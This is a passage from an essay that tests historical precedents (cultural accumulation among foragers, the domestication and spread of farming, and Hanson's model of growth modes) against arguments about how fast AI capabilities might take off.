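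Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute this history. They say that bone points are the only artefact we know the Tasmanians gave up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder. This is a serious problem for Henrich's interpretation, because his model predicts that the hardest skills will disappear first. One archaeologist has also questioned the evidence for fishing, suggesting that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, though Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

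Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents rather than all copying the best performer. If everyone learned only from a parent, population size would make no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that people usually start with their parents and then copy someone better if they notice one. Henrich's 2004 model already allowed for this. If learners copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time, the change in each generation shrinks to p times its former size, but the critical population stays the same. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), had also found that the model largely held up under more cautious assumptions. The 2016 reply defends the model well but not the Tasmanian example, which Henrich and colleagues left for a separate paper,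 writing that little in the theory depends on it.

### Islands, foragers and paper planes

Oceania offers a better test because it contains many islands with populations of very different sizes. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten groups of fisher-farmers used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying shellfish off a reef had one part, for example, while a baited crab trap had sixteen. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. (The economist Michael Kremer found a similar ordering among whole regions that rising seas had isolated.)

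Kline and Boyd's sample of ten groups is small. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies tend to have specialists, who master difficult crafts by practising them more, and that Kline and Boyd did not control for this. Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running short of food. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues answer that several of the negative studies counted only the members of each group, although those people also learned from neighbouring groups.

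Both positive studies looked at societies that grew food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) covers 40 such groups. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in their number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. The evidence is weaker for foragers, the people who matter for the period before farming.

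Laboratory results also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups were better at keeping and improving skills. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports a paper-plane experiment in which designs improved over successive "generations" when each participant learned from one earlier person, but not when each learned from two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded people's memories. Both sides accept that human knowledge accumulates across people, but they disagree about whether the number of people determines how fast. Nobody has shown convincingly that it does for foragers.

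### The long wait for farming

The archaeological timescale weakens the case for treating early humans as a precedent for fast growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground?* (2024) points out that people spent most of the past 300,000 years in small foraging bands, and that the first complex societies began to develop only about 10,000 years ago. That leaves a gap of about 290,000 years, or more than 11,000 generations of 25 years each. If a brain like ours were enough to start rapid growth, complex societies should have appeared much sooner.

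The collective explanation fits the delay better, because small, scattered bands would invent slowly and might lose some of what they had learned. Henrich speculated that group size could also explain why Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, had simpler tools than modern humans. But the delay is still puzzling, because a feedback between population and technology could in principle have begun much earlier than it did.

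### What evolution was selecting for

Yudkowsky could accept the slow start and still point out that apes evolved into humans in only a few million years. If small changes to a brain made such a difference, small changes to an AI might too. Christiano objected that evolution, unlike AI companies, had not been selecting for skill at technology or culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at either could go unused for a long time. An individual also gains little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group, so selection for teaching is weak.

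The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gave a rough probability that each was the main one:

- Culture is not worth much until an animal's other mental skills are good enough (40%).
- Culture would have been useful, but evolution had trouble selecting for it, because language needs both a speaker and a listener who can trust each other (45%).
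- The skills behind culture are complicated and take a long time to evolve (15%).

Christiano's argument fits the second explanation best. The first would allow a sudden jump even under steady selection. For instance, if each person copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more useful. A commenter replied that easy skills would start to spread before difficult ones, so the total number of skills might still rise smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but added that accurate copying matters more when one skill depends on another.

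Ngo also doubted that developers would keep finding every simple, powerful change. They might miss one for years while computers got faster, then gain a great deal at once when they found it. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, answered that what is being selected for matters more than how cleverly anyone searches. For example, someone who studies physics for years before taking up abstract algebra will improve at algebra abruptly, because they hadn't been trying to learn it.

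Christiano's objection seriously weakens the inference from the jump between apes and humans to a similar jump in AI. The human jump may have been abrupt because evolution had done little to select for culture, and AI developers have no reason to overlook it in the same way. They can still miss things, so a jump in AI remains possible, but expecting one requires evidence from AI itself.

### Copies that share what they learn

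Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human progress sped up once people could build on what earlier generations had learned. Each animal starts learning almost from scratch, and most of what it has learned is lost when it dies. The comparison with AI seems to fail here, because AI training doesn't repeatedly discard learning in this way. Language models absorb a large part of human culture before anyone uses them, so they can't get the same one-time gain by discovering culture.

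A population of AI copies could still share new knowledge far better than foragers did. Software can copy a trained system exactly, so α in Henrich's model could fall to zero, and no minimum population would be needed to avoid losing skills. But perfect copying also reduces β to zero, which stops all improvement. However many copies there are, they make progress only if they try different things, identify which attempt worked best, and pass the result on.

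*If Anyone Builds It* estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They form a population in Henrich's sense only if what one learns reaches the others. Even then, his equation predicts only a limited benefit from adding more learners. With α at zero and β fixed, going from a thousand independent learners to a million does not quite double the gain in each round. A different model, in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), predicts a much larger benefit because people can combine old tools into new ones. In that model, joining two isolated populations of equal size produces between two and eight times as many tools as the two would have had separately. Because the models differ so much, it is hard to predict from human culture alone how much a million AI copies would achieve.

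Speed could matter more than population size. A human generation takes decades, while software copies might try a change, test it and share it within minutes if the test is quick.

The AI copies might also keep their lead more easily than any band of foragers could. Foragers could learn to make a better net by watching their neighbours, but a company can share discoveries among its AI copies without showing them to rivals. The company would still not be repeating what early foragers did, because its AI would start with knowledge that took humanity hundreds of thousands of years to collect.

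## The first farming communities

The first farmers fit the seed hypothesis better than foragers do, because their growth had an obvious feedback loop. A few villages began to sow wild grasses, and several thousand years later people in some of the same regions lived in states with armies and tax collectors. Yudkowsky thought farming was too low a standard for an AI takeoff, while Hanson counted it among the three events that had caused a lasting increase in the rate of human growth. Since their debate in 2008, archaeologists and geneticists have learned much more about how fast farming developed and who gained from it.

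The loop has four steps:

1. People sow and tend wild plants, and get more food from each hectare than they could by gathering.
2. The extra food supports more children, and a settled mother can raise them closer together than one who has to keep moving camp.
3. A larger, denser settlement relies more on its fields, so it plants more of them.
4. Each round of harvesting and sowing favours the plants that suit people best, so later harvests improve.

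*Human-Plant Coevolution* models the origin of agriculture as a process in which people and domesticated plants both benefit and come to depend more strongly on each other. If the number of farmers and the quality of their crops had kept raising each other without limit, growth could have been faster than exponential.

### Many beginnings after the ice age

People domesticated plants or animals independently in at least 11 regions, according to *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014), and possibly in more than 20, according to *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014). Most of these efforts began either about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The Mexican farmers who domesticated maize, for example, could not have learned the idea from wheat growers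 in southwest Asia.

This timing suggests that farming depended on outside conditions. People had foraged for more than 95% of our species' existence, and then several unconnected groups took up farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The new climate was warmer and steadier, with more carbon dioxide in the air, all of which help crops grow. People also needed wild species they could domesticate. But climate can't be the whole explanation, since many regions began farming thousands of years after the warming. Larson and colleagues write that researchers still disagree about the causes.

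The loop may not always have started with crops. Researchers at the University of Utah used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct past populations in eastern North America. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until about 5,200 years ago. People in the region domesticated their first plants only around 5,000 years ago, so a shortage of wild food may have pushed them into it. Fuller and colleagues note that several seed crops there were domesticated in form by 4,000 years ago, but people only came to prefer them to wild nuts in the last 2,000 years.

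Farming began on a small scale. The earliest rice fields that archaeologists have found in China, from about 6,000 years ago, are plots each less than two metres across. Early farmers also didn't need a theory of plant breeding, because ordinary harvesting could change a crop without anyone intending it.

### How long it took to tame a cereal

Ripe ears of wild wheat and barley break apart and scatter their grain, which botanists call shattering. A few mutant plants keep their grain. These mutants reproduce badly in the wild, but they are overrepresented in the grain people gather when they cut ripe ears with a sickle. If people sow some of that grain, the trait spreads. Archaeologists can follow the change in old plant remains because shattering leaves smooth scars and threshing leaves rough ones.

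Larson and colleagues report that this change took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years in wheat, barley and rice. Some researchers used to think that farmers could have completed it in 100 to 200 years. Fuller and colleagues also compared how fast crops and wild species changed, measured in haldanes. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Wild plants and animals in earlier studies averaged about 0.03 haldanes, and most crops changed at similar rates. Early farmers therefore improved plants no faster than natural selection did. Turing had expected an experimenter to beat evolution by finding the cause of each weakness and fixing it, but the first farmers mostly did not look for causes.

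According to *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River*, the non-shattering trait took almost five thousand years to become fixed in rice, although simulations suggest that harvesting with sickles could have fixed it within two centuries. Early growers may have sown grain from the wrong part of the harvest, or planted so close to wild rice that their crop kept crossing with it. They also had plenty of wild food, which gave them little reason to depend on rice.

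Some early improvements may not have been inherited. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) examines barley from two ancient settlements in southern Jordan. At one of them, el-Hemmeh, the average grain was 2.40 millimetres across in the older layers and 2.47 in layers more than a thousand years younger. The older barley still shattered like a wild plant, so its grains had grown large before its ears stopped shattering. Carbon isotopes in the grain indicate how much water a plant had, and at el-Hemmeh the bigger grains tended to come from better-watered plants. Water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size, and the other settlement had smaller grains despite wetter conditions, so there must have been other causes too. But any gain that came from extra water would disappear in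 a dry year, and could not give the next generation of plants a better start.

Not everyone accepts the slow timetable. *When half is more than the whole* warns against reading the changing mix of scars as a simple record of progress, since both kinds of scar turn up in plant remains from long before farming. About 10% of the scars on modern wild barley are also rough. Genetic evidence, however, supports the slow account. *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* compares the genomes of 682 living barley samples and 23 archaeological ones, and concludes that domesticated barley emerged over a long period when people were already cultivating the wild plant. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, find that scholars still disagree, though over the past decade opinion has begun to move towards seeing domestication as a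 slow and unconscious process.

Rye and kodo millet, an Indian grain, began as weeds in farmers' fields and later became crops. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, found that such plants changed faster than the early cereals, probably because experienced farmers chose the plants they wanted. This is the best evidence in the farming record that people got better at making improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires. But the gain took several thousand years to appear, and it came from knowledge passed between farmers whose brains had not changed.

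### One kilometre a year

In the 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza measured how fast farming spread across Europe. For each of many sites, they plotted the earliest radiocarbon date for farming against the site's distance from where farming had started. The slope gave a speed of about 1.08 kilometres a year. A later estimate by Ron Pinhasi and colleagues ranges from 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year.

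At that speed, farming would take about 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres. Farmers moved much faster than this average along the Mediterranean coast and up the great river valleys. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the inland route from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. Their model almost never reproduced the known spread unless about 2% of moves were long jumps of several hundred kilometres.

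When farming advances at a steady speed, the farmed area grows more slowly than exponentially, although the farmers at the frontier may be multiplying exponentially. If farming spreads from one point at one kilometre a year in every direction, the area rises with the square of the time. The rate at which the farmers gain land is then proportional to the square root of the land they already hold, which means k = 0.5 in the growth equation. The farmed area would reach about 3.1 million square kilometres after 1,000 years, then take 414 years to double, 586 to double again and 828 to double a third time. Each doubling takes longer because only the people near the edge can settle new land, and the edge is a shrinking share of the farmed area.

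### Farmers who moved and foragers who learned

Farming could have spread because farmers had large families whose children settled new land, or because foragers copied their farming neighbours. Either process would produce a moving frontier, and the frontier's speed is only weak evidence of which one occurred. Ancient DNA can distinguish them, because foragers who learned to farm would still have foragers' genes.

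LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated individual people who moved, had children, competed for food and sometimes taught a forager to farm. Each forager who became a farmer diluted the farmers' Anatolian ancestry, and the dilution accumulated as the frontier advanced, so frequent teaching would leave very little of that ancestry in western Europe. In the simulations, even 3 conversions a year for every 1,000 farmers reduced Anatolian ancestry to less than half across most of the map. A rate of about 1 per 1,000 best fitted DNA from 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Learning at that rate made the frontier move only about 0.5% faster.

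European farming therefore spread almost entirely through the farmers' own descendants. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* reports roughly 80% farmer and 20% forager ancestry, with the forager share rising over time. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that mixing between the two groups at a typical place increased for about 70 generations (some 1,750 years) after farmers arrived, though the data would also allow a much shorter or longer period. They also estimate that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure of population size, was about five times that of the foragers.

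These findings raise a problem for Hanson's view that farming involved much more information leakage than the origin of life did. Fields are hard to hide, and European foragers lived near farmers for centuries, but few took up the whole way of life. Seeing farming done was not enough, because learning it also required seed, animals, suitable soil and several years without a disastrous harvest.

The foragers of the lower Rhine and Meuse are the best-studied exception. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, analysed the genomes of 112 people from the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Farmers replaced 70 to 100% of local ancestry in most of Europe, but here people with about half forager ancestry persisted some three thousand years longer than in most regions. All 43 early and middle Neolithic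 men had Y chromosomes from forager lines, while most of the mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, came from farmers. Foraging communities had apparently taken in farmer women, who may have brought knowledge of farming. The communities grew some crops but kept hunting, gathering and fishing, because the wetlands were rich in wild food and poorly suited to the standard kind of farming.

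Foragers closer to the origins of farming adopted it more quickly. LaPolice and colleagues note that farming arose separately in several parts of the Fertile Crescent, among genetically distinct peoples, and that the foragers of Anatolia became farmers themselves before their descendants spread into Europe. So several peoples shared the lead from early on in the region where farming began, and the lead became large only where farmers met people with no similar tradition.

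The early farmers did not keep their gains either. Between 3000 and 2500 BCE, people with ancestry from the steppes north of the Black Sea spread across much of Europe. Olalde and colleagues find that a mixed group formed around the lower Rhine and Meuse, then expanded into Britain, where it was the main source of the ancestry that replaced 90 to 100% of the earlier farmers' ancestry. The newcomers also farmed, so starting earlier did not protect the first farmers from later rivals who had adopted farming too.

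### More births and more deaths

Cemeteries provide evidence for the second step of the loop, from food to children. In *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions*, Bocquet-Appel (2011) used data from 200 cemeteries and found an abrupt increase in fertility as people took up farming. He inferred this from the proportion of young people among the skeletons. A high proportion is mainly a sign of a high birth rate, rather than of high child mortality, because a community with many births has more young people, and so more of them among its dead.

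*When the world's population took off* puts the increase at about two births per woman. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that the median index of young skeletons rose from 0.16 before farming to 0.27 after it. The index rose for around 720 years from the first signs of farming, then stayed fairly level for nearly 1,000. Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006) reports that Bocquet-Appel and Stephan Naji found a parallel change in the Americas, where farming began thousands of years later.

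Two extra births per woman would have caused explosive population growth if nothing else had changed. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used survival rates from modern foragers to calculate that a population growing at 0.04% a year needs about 4.11 births per woman. Raising this by 0.04 births doubles the growth rate. By the same arithmetic, 6.11 births would mean growth of about 1.6% a year, and after a thousand years at that rate, a village would have several million times its original population.

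No farming population grew anywhere near that much, so deaths must have risen nearly as much as births. The cemetery index doesn't measure mortality, so it can't show this directly, but farmers' health did get worse. Researchers associate the change to farming with poorer nutrition and more disease, which spreads easily in crowded villages. The loop increased the population by producing more food, but the resulting crowding also caused many deaths.

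### Counting radiocarbon dates

Zahid and colleagues went further and questioned whether farming had sped up population growth at all. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other material that archaeologists can date, so the number of dates from each century is a rough guide to how many people were alive. The team collected 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Each date is uncertain, so they spread it over the range of years in which it might fall and added all the spreads together. Older material is more likely to have decayed, so they corrected the total for this and then fitted an exponential curve.

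Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.041% a year, which doubles a population in around 1,700 years, about twice Hanson's doubling time for the farming era. Similar studies found about the same rate among foragers in Australia and among Europeans who were farming or beginning to farm. Zahid and colleagues concluded that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or our biology, set the growth rate, rather than farming. If they are right, the growth that Hanson credits to farming began among foragers, with the warmer climate.

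The method has well-known faults. A thoroughly excavated village can look more crowded than it was, and Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes how careful teams remove duplicate dates from the same site before they count. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, found a deeper problem. Most foragers studied in recent times grew by 1 to 3% a year, at which rate 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years. Tax records show that the Sámi population of northern Scandinavia also grew by 1 to 3% a year for a while, then crashed because of war or hunger, which shows how foragers could grow that fast without filling the world.

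Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such swings by simulating a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years and drawing 5,000 imaginary dates from it. The dates showed only the long-term average. A rate of 0.04% therefore reflects how slowly the number of people the land could support was rising, not how fast people could multiply when they had the chance.

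Average growth rates over long periods can also hide a single large increase in population. Suppose that farming let a region's population grow fivefold in 500 years, after which the old growth rate of 0.04% resumed. Over 7,000 years, the average would be about 0.06% instead of 0.04%. Zahid and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.05% for the whole of North America, give or take 0.03 percentage points, so a measurement of that precision could easily miss a fivefold increase. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* examined a much shorter period in southern Japan and found a considerable change in the growth rate about 100 years after the first rice farming.

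The cemeteries and the radiocarbon dates are compatible if farming raised the number of people a region could feed, and births exceeded deaths for a few centuries until the population approached the new limit. Growth would then have returned to something like its old slow rate. This gives little support to the idea that farming immediately made human growth permanently faster, though later inventions by those larger populations may have done so.

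### Booms that collapsed

In some places a decline followed the burst. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates to track activity in the central Mediterranean, which began to grow about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for roughly a thousand years. The first farmers of central Europe, called the Linearbandkeramik after the lines on their pottery, went through a crisis that left massacre sites, mass graves and many abandoned settlements.

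Kondor and Turchin (2024) argue mathematically, in *Soil Fertility Depletion is not a Credible Mechanism for Population Boom/Bust Cycles*, that exhausted soil is not a credible cause of the collapses. A herd that hunters have nearly wiped out recovers slowly because few animals remain to breed, so the hunters can outgrow their food supply. Soil nutrients don't have to breed, and they recover quickly compared with the growth of a human population. Farmers on worn soil should therefore settle at a stable number rather than swing between boom and collapse. Climate is another possible cause. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* uses data from more than 15,000 European sites to match population cycles lasting several centuries to changes in the sun and in the stability of the climate. A match in timing doesn't prove that climate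 caused the collapses, and the massacres show that people did some of the damage themselves.

### From fields to states

Farming is a stronger precedent for takeoff if it led to large states more or less automatically. The geographer Jared Diamond comes close to saying it did. He argues that the age and productivity of a region's farming explain when it acquired governments. Europe, for example, began to get productive farming 9,000 years ago and had states by at least 4,000 years ago. Africa south of the equator got less productive farming about 2,000 years ago, and states later still. Even on his account, Europe took about 5,000 years to go from farming to states.

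In *Agriculture and Social Complexity. Durations and productivities of farming*, Turchin agrees that farming was necessary for complex societies. Some foragers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest, had elaborate cultures, but their societies never numbered more than thousands of people. He denies that farming was sufficient. Mediterranean farmers in antiquity harvested about ten seeds for each one they planted, while northwestern Europeans in the eighth and ninth centuries harvested two. Yet the most effective governments in Europe today are in Germany and Scandinavia, and two of the largest empires in history came from Russia and Mongolia, where crops grow poorly. Turchin admits that anyone can pick examples to suit an argument, and calls for systematic data from many societies.

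He and his colleagues have since gathered such data. *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that intensive farming packs people together until they meet too many strangers to rely on personal acquaintance, so a society needs formal institutions to hold together. The model predicts that institutional complexity rises with the sixth root of population, so a society with a million times as many people would need only about ten times the complexity. Data on hundreds of societies from the past 12,000 years support this prediction. This explains how farmers could organise themselves on a vast scale once they had institutions, but it doesn't show that they were bound to invent them. Turchin's distinction between a necessary and a sufficient condition still seems right, since farming made states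 possible but in some places thousands of years passed before anyone built one.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The cereals that early farmers grew gave one harvest a year, so a change that took 2,500 years had about 2,500 rounds of selection. A program that could alter itself and test the result in ten minutes would complete as many rounds in about 17 days. But if each round required training a new model for a month, 2,500 rounds would take more than 200 years. The fact that crops were domesticated slowly is therefore not evidence that software must improve slowly. However, software's speed helps only when a quick test can identify a real improvement.

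AI developers also know what they are trying to improve. The first farmers selected mostly by accident, and the rice simulations suggest that accidental selection could be at least twenty times slower than deliberate selection. Developers measure each version and keep the better one, as the later growers of rye probably did, so the farming record probably understates how fast a deliberate process could go.

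Farming is a precedent for a whole population outgrowing its neighbours, but a poor one for a single project gaining and keeping a lead. No village or family ever controlled farming. Farmers displaced foragers because they were more numerous and because the two groups used land in incompatible ways. Software doesn't compete for land in this way. Crops had to adapt to local soil, but anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it at once on suitable computers. A leak might have helped a European forager very little, whereas a leaked model could let a rival company catch up overnight.

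Running more copies of a program takes more computers and electricity, much as feeding more farmers took more land. But farmers could raise another generation before anyone knew whether the land would feed it, and disease and hunger then reduced the population. Software can't multiply beyond what the available computers can run, so the number of copies would grow only as fast as people, or the AI itself, could build more computers.

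## Growth as a sequence of faster eras, from foraging to industry

Evidence from cemeteries and radiocarbon dates leaves it doubtful that farming made human growth permanently faster. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) claims that it did, based on estimates of world output over the past two million years. He fitted curves to these estimates and found three eras (foraging, farming and industry), each with its own roughly constant growth rate. He calls such an era a growth mode. The paper is best known for extending the pattern to a fourth era, in which the economy would double every week or two.

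### Fitting the curves

There are no economic records from the Stone Age, so the series starts from guesses about population. The economic historian Brad DeLong converted these into world product, the total value of goods and services, by assuming that people lived near subsistence and that their numbers grew faster when they were slightly better off. Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC onwards but replaced the older ones with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

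His first model adds several exponential curves together:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Here W is world product, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each A is that mode's size when t is zero. A fast-growing mode may be too small to notice for a long time, but eventually it outgrows the slower ones, and the whole economy then grows at its rate. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. One, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era and seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

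He therefore tried a second model, in which a number a controls how sharply one mode takes over from another:

W = (X^a + Y^a)^(1/a)

X is the old mode and Y is the new one. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. If a is above 1, the modes substitute for each other and the total stays close to whichever is larger. If a is below 1, they complement each other and the transition is gradual. Three modes combined this way fit slightly better than four added together, with an average error of 1.7% instead of 1.8%, and both models have eight adjustable numbers.

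| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Doubling time, CES with three |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Under the CES formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is Y^a/(X^a + Y^a). Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the shift to farming, and farming's weight then rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. That is only 1% of a forager doubling time, so the change looks sudden compared with earlier growth. He estimated a at 0.094 for the shift to industry, where the same rise in weight takes about 430 years, nearly half of a farming doubling time.

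Hanson thinks the farming transition was sharp because farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming, by contrast, helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories gave farmers better technology. He admits this reading is too literal. In the CES fit, industry doesn't overtake the old mode until 2020, so much of the modern economy outside farming has to count as part of the old mode.

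That late date also explains the figure of 6.3 years. The world economy has never doubled that fast, but it would approach that pace once the transition was complete. The formula gives industry a weight of about 45% in 2000, which implies a doubling time of about 14 years, close to the 15 years that Hanson gave for the economy at the time.

### Nine to sixteen days

In the CES fit, the doubling time was 224,000 years for foraging, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Farming therefore grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. The extrapolation assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of these. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 144 gives a new doubling time of 16 days, and dividing it by 246 gives just over nine days.

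An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow about seven-million-fold in a year. World product doubled about nine times during the foraging era and about eight times during the farming era, so an era with a similar number of doublings would last only four or five months. Hanson expected physical limits to curb such growth. Even an economy that doubled only every two years would complete twenty doublings in forty years, and no era so far has had that many.

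Hanson presents all this conditionally. In the abstract of a later version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) opens by saying he expects an upheaval more dramatic than farming or industry. He then complained on his blog that this was too bold, and that his last draft had said such a change "may follow".

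The caution is justified, because two speed-ups are too few to establish a pattern, and the similarity between 144 and 246 could easily be a coincidence. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

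The result also depends heavily on the model. Hanson's sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, but the next doubling time it predicts ranges from about 20 days to four years, depending on which earlier speed-up repeats. In June 1998, when he announced an early version of the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years. The 2008 article divides a doubling time of 15 years by speed-ups of 60 to 250 and reports "a week to a month", but the division gives 22 to 91 days.

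Observed growth rates imply an even longer doubling time. The Economist's *Eureka all day long* (2025) puts average world growth at 0.1% a year in the seventeen centuries before 1700, and at 2.8% in the twentieth century, when output doubled every 25 years. Another 28-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about eleven months. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* starts from the same three eras and expects a fourth in which the economy takes years to double. The range of nine to sixteen days looks precise mainly because both ends are calculated from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which nobody has observed.

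By the CES formula, world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Growth was still rapid by historical standards, but it did not speed up as forecast.

Hanson ran a similar check, using only the data up to 1900 to forecast the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold over the century. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but the CES model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold because it put the transition in 2060. The CES model still gave almost the same industrial doubling time as before, 6.4 years, and he concluded that it was better at estimating speeds than dates.

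The dates for the next transition vary just as widely. If the industrial mode lasted as many doublings of world product as foraging or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings slightly differently changes the dates to 2067 and 2075. A comparison with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson treats as an earlier mode, gives 2072 or 2120.

### Guesses about the past, and a choice of eras

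The forager doubling time comes from little more than one division. Growing from ten thousand people to about four million takes 8.6 doublings, and two million years divided by 8.6 is roughly 230,000 years. The series has only one estimate between those two populations, so it would hide booms and crashes even more completely than radiocarbon dates do.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". A reader asked whether the people who estimated output had already assumed exponential growth. This is a fair worry about the early figures, since anyone filling a long gap between two guesses is likely to draw a smooth curve.

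Better data could greatly change the estimated speed-ups. If forager populations just before farming typically doubled every 1,700 years, as those in Wyoming and Colorado seem to have done, farming made growth about twice as fast, not 246 times as fast.

Hanson also had considerable freedom in choosing the eras. One of his two fits has three modes and the other has four, and in 2008 he counted as many as five by adding the growth of brains and of the universe. According to The Roots of Progress, the economist Thomas Philippon used statistical tests to find breaks in productivity growth around 1650, 1830 and 1930. All three fall within a single transition in Hanson's CES model. Railways may explain the second break and the electrification of factories the third, but the cause of the first is less clear.

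Growth within an era may not be exponential either. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity rises by similar amounts rather than similar percentages. Its percentage growth rate would then fall over time unless something made those amounts larger. This doesn't directly refute Hanson, because the finding is about productivity, and total output also depends on population and investment. But it does make a constant growth rate seem less like the natural state of an economy.

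Another objection is that Hanson's sum of exponentials has little theory behind it. Roodman points out that, taken literally, it requires every economic revolution to have begun two million years ago and grown steadily until it was large enough to measure. In the four-term model, for example, industry doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest term in 1903. A thousand years earlier it would have been about 10^20 times smaller, which is much less than one person's output.

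Hanson suggests, more plausibly, that a new growth mode can't start until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may make more attempts at finding one. Either version would explain why industry didn't begin among foragers. We can't tell from the fitted curves which conditions mattered, so we need to look at the place where industry began.

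### Britain before and after 1760

Britain's economy had been growing for centuries before the Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760. Output rose by an average of about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, partly because the population was recovering from the Black Death. At that rate it doubled about every 116 years, nearly eight times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode.

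Britain's economic growth sped up gradually after 1760, taking decades to reach only about three times its earlier average. In 1992 the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by about 1.4% a year between 1780 and 1801, and by 1.9% between 1801 and 1831. Earlier estimates for the same periods were 2.1% and 3.1%. After 1831, growth averaged roughly 2% until the early twentieth century.

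The rest of the world had also begun to change. Ben Garfinkel, discussing his paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* with readers, says we can be fairly confident that the world economy grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500. Coal can't explain this, because it mattered little before the nineteenth century. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably account for much of the population growth, and their arrival was a one-time gain.

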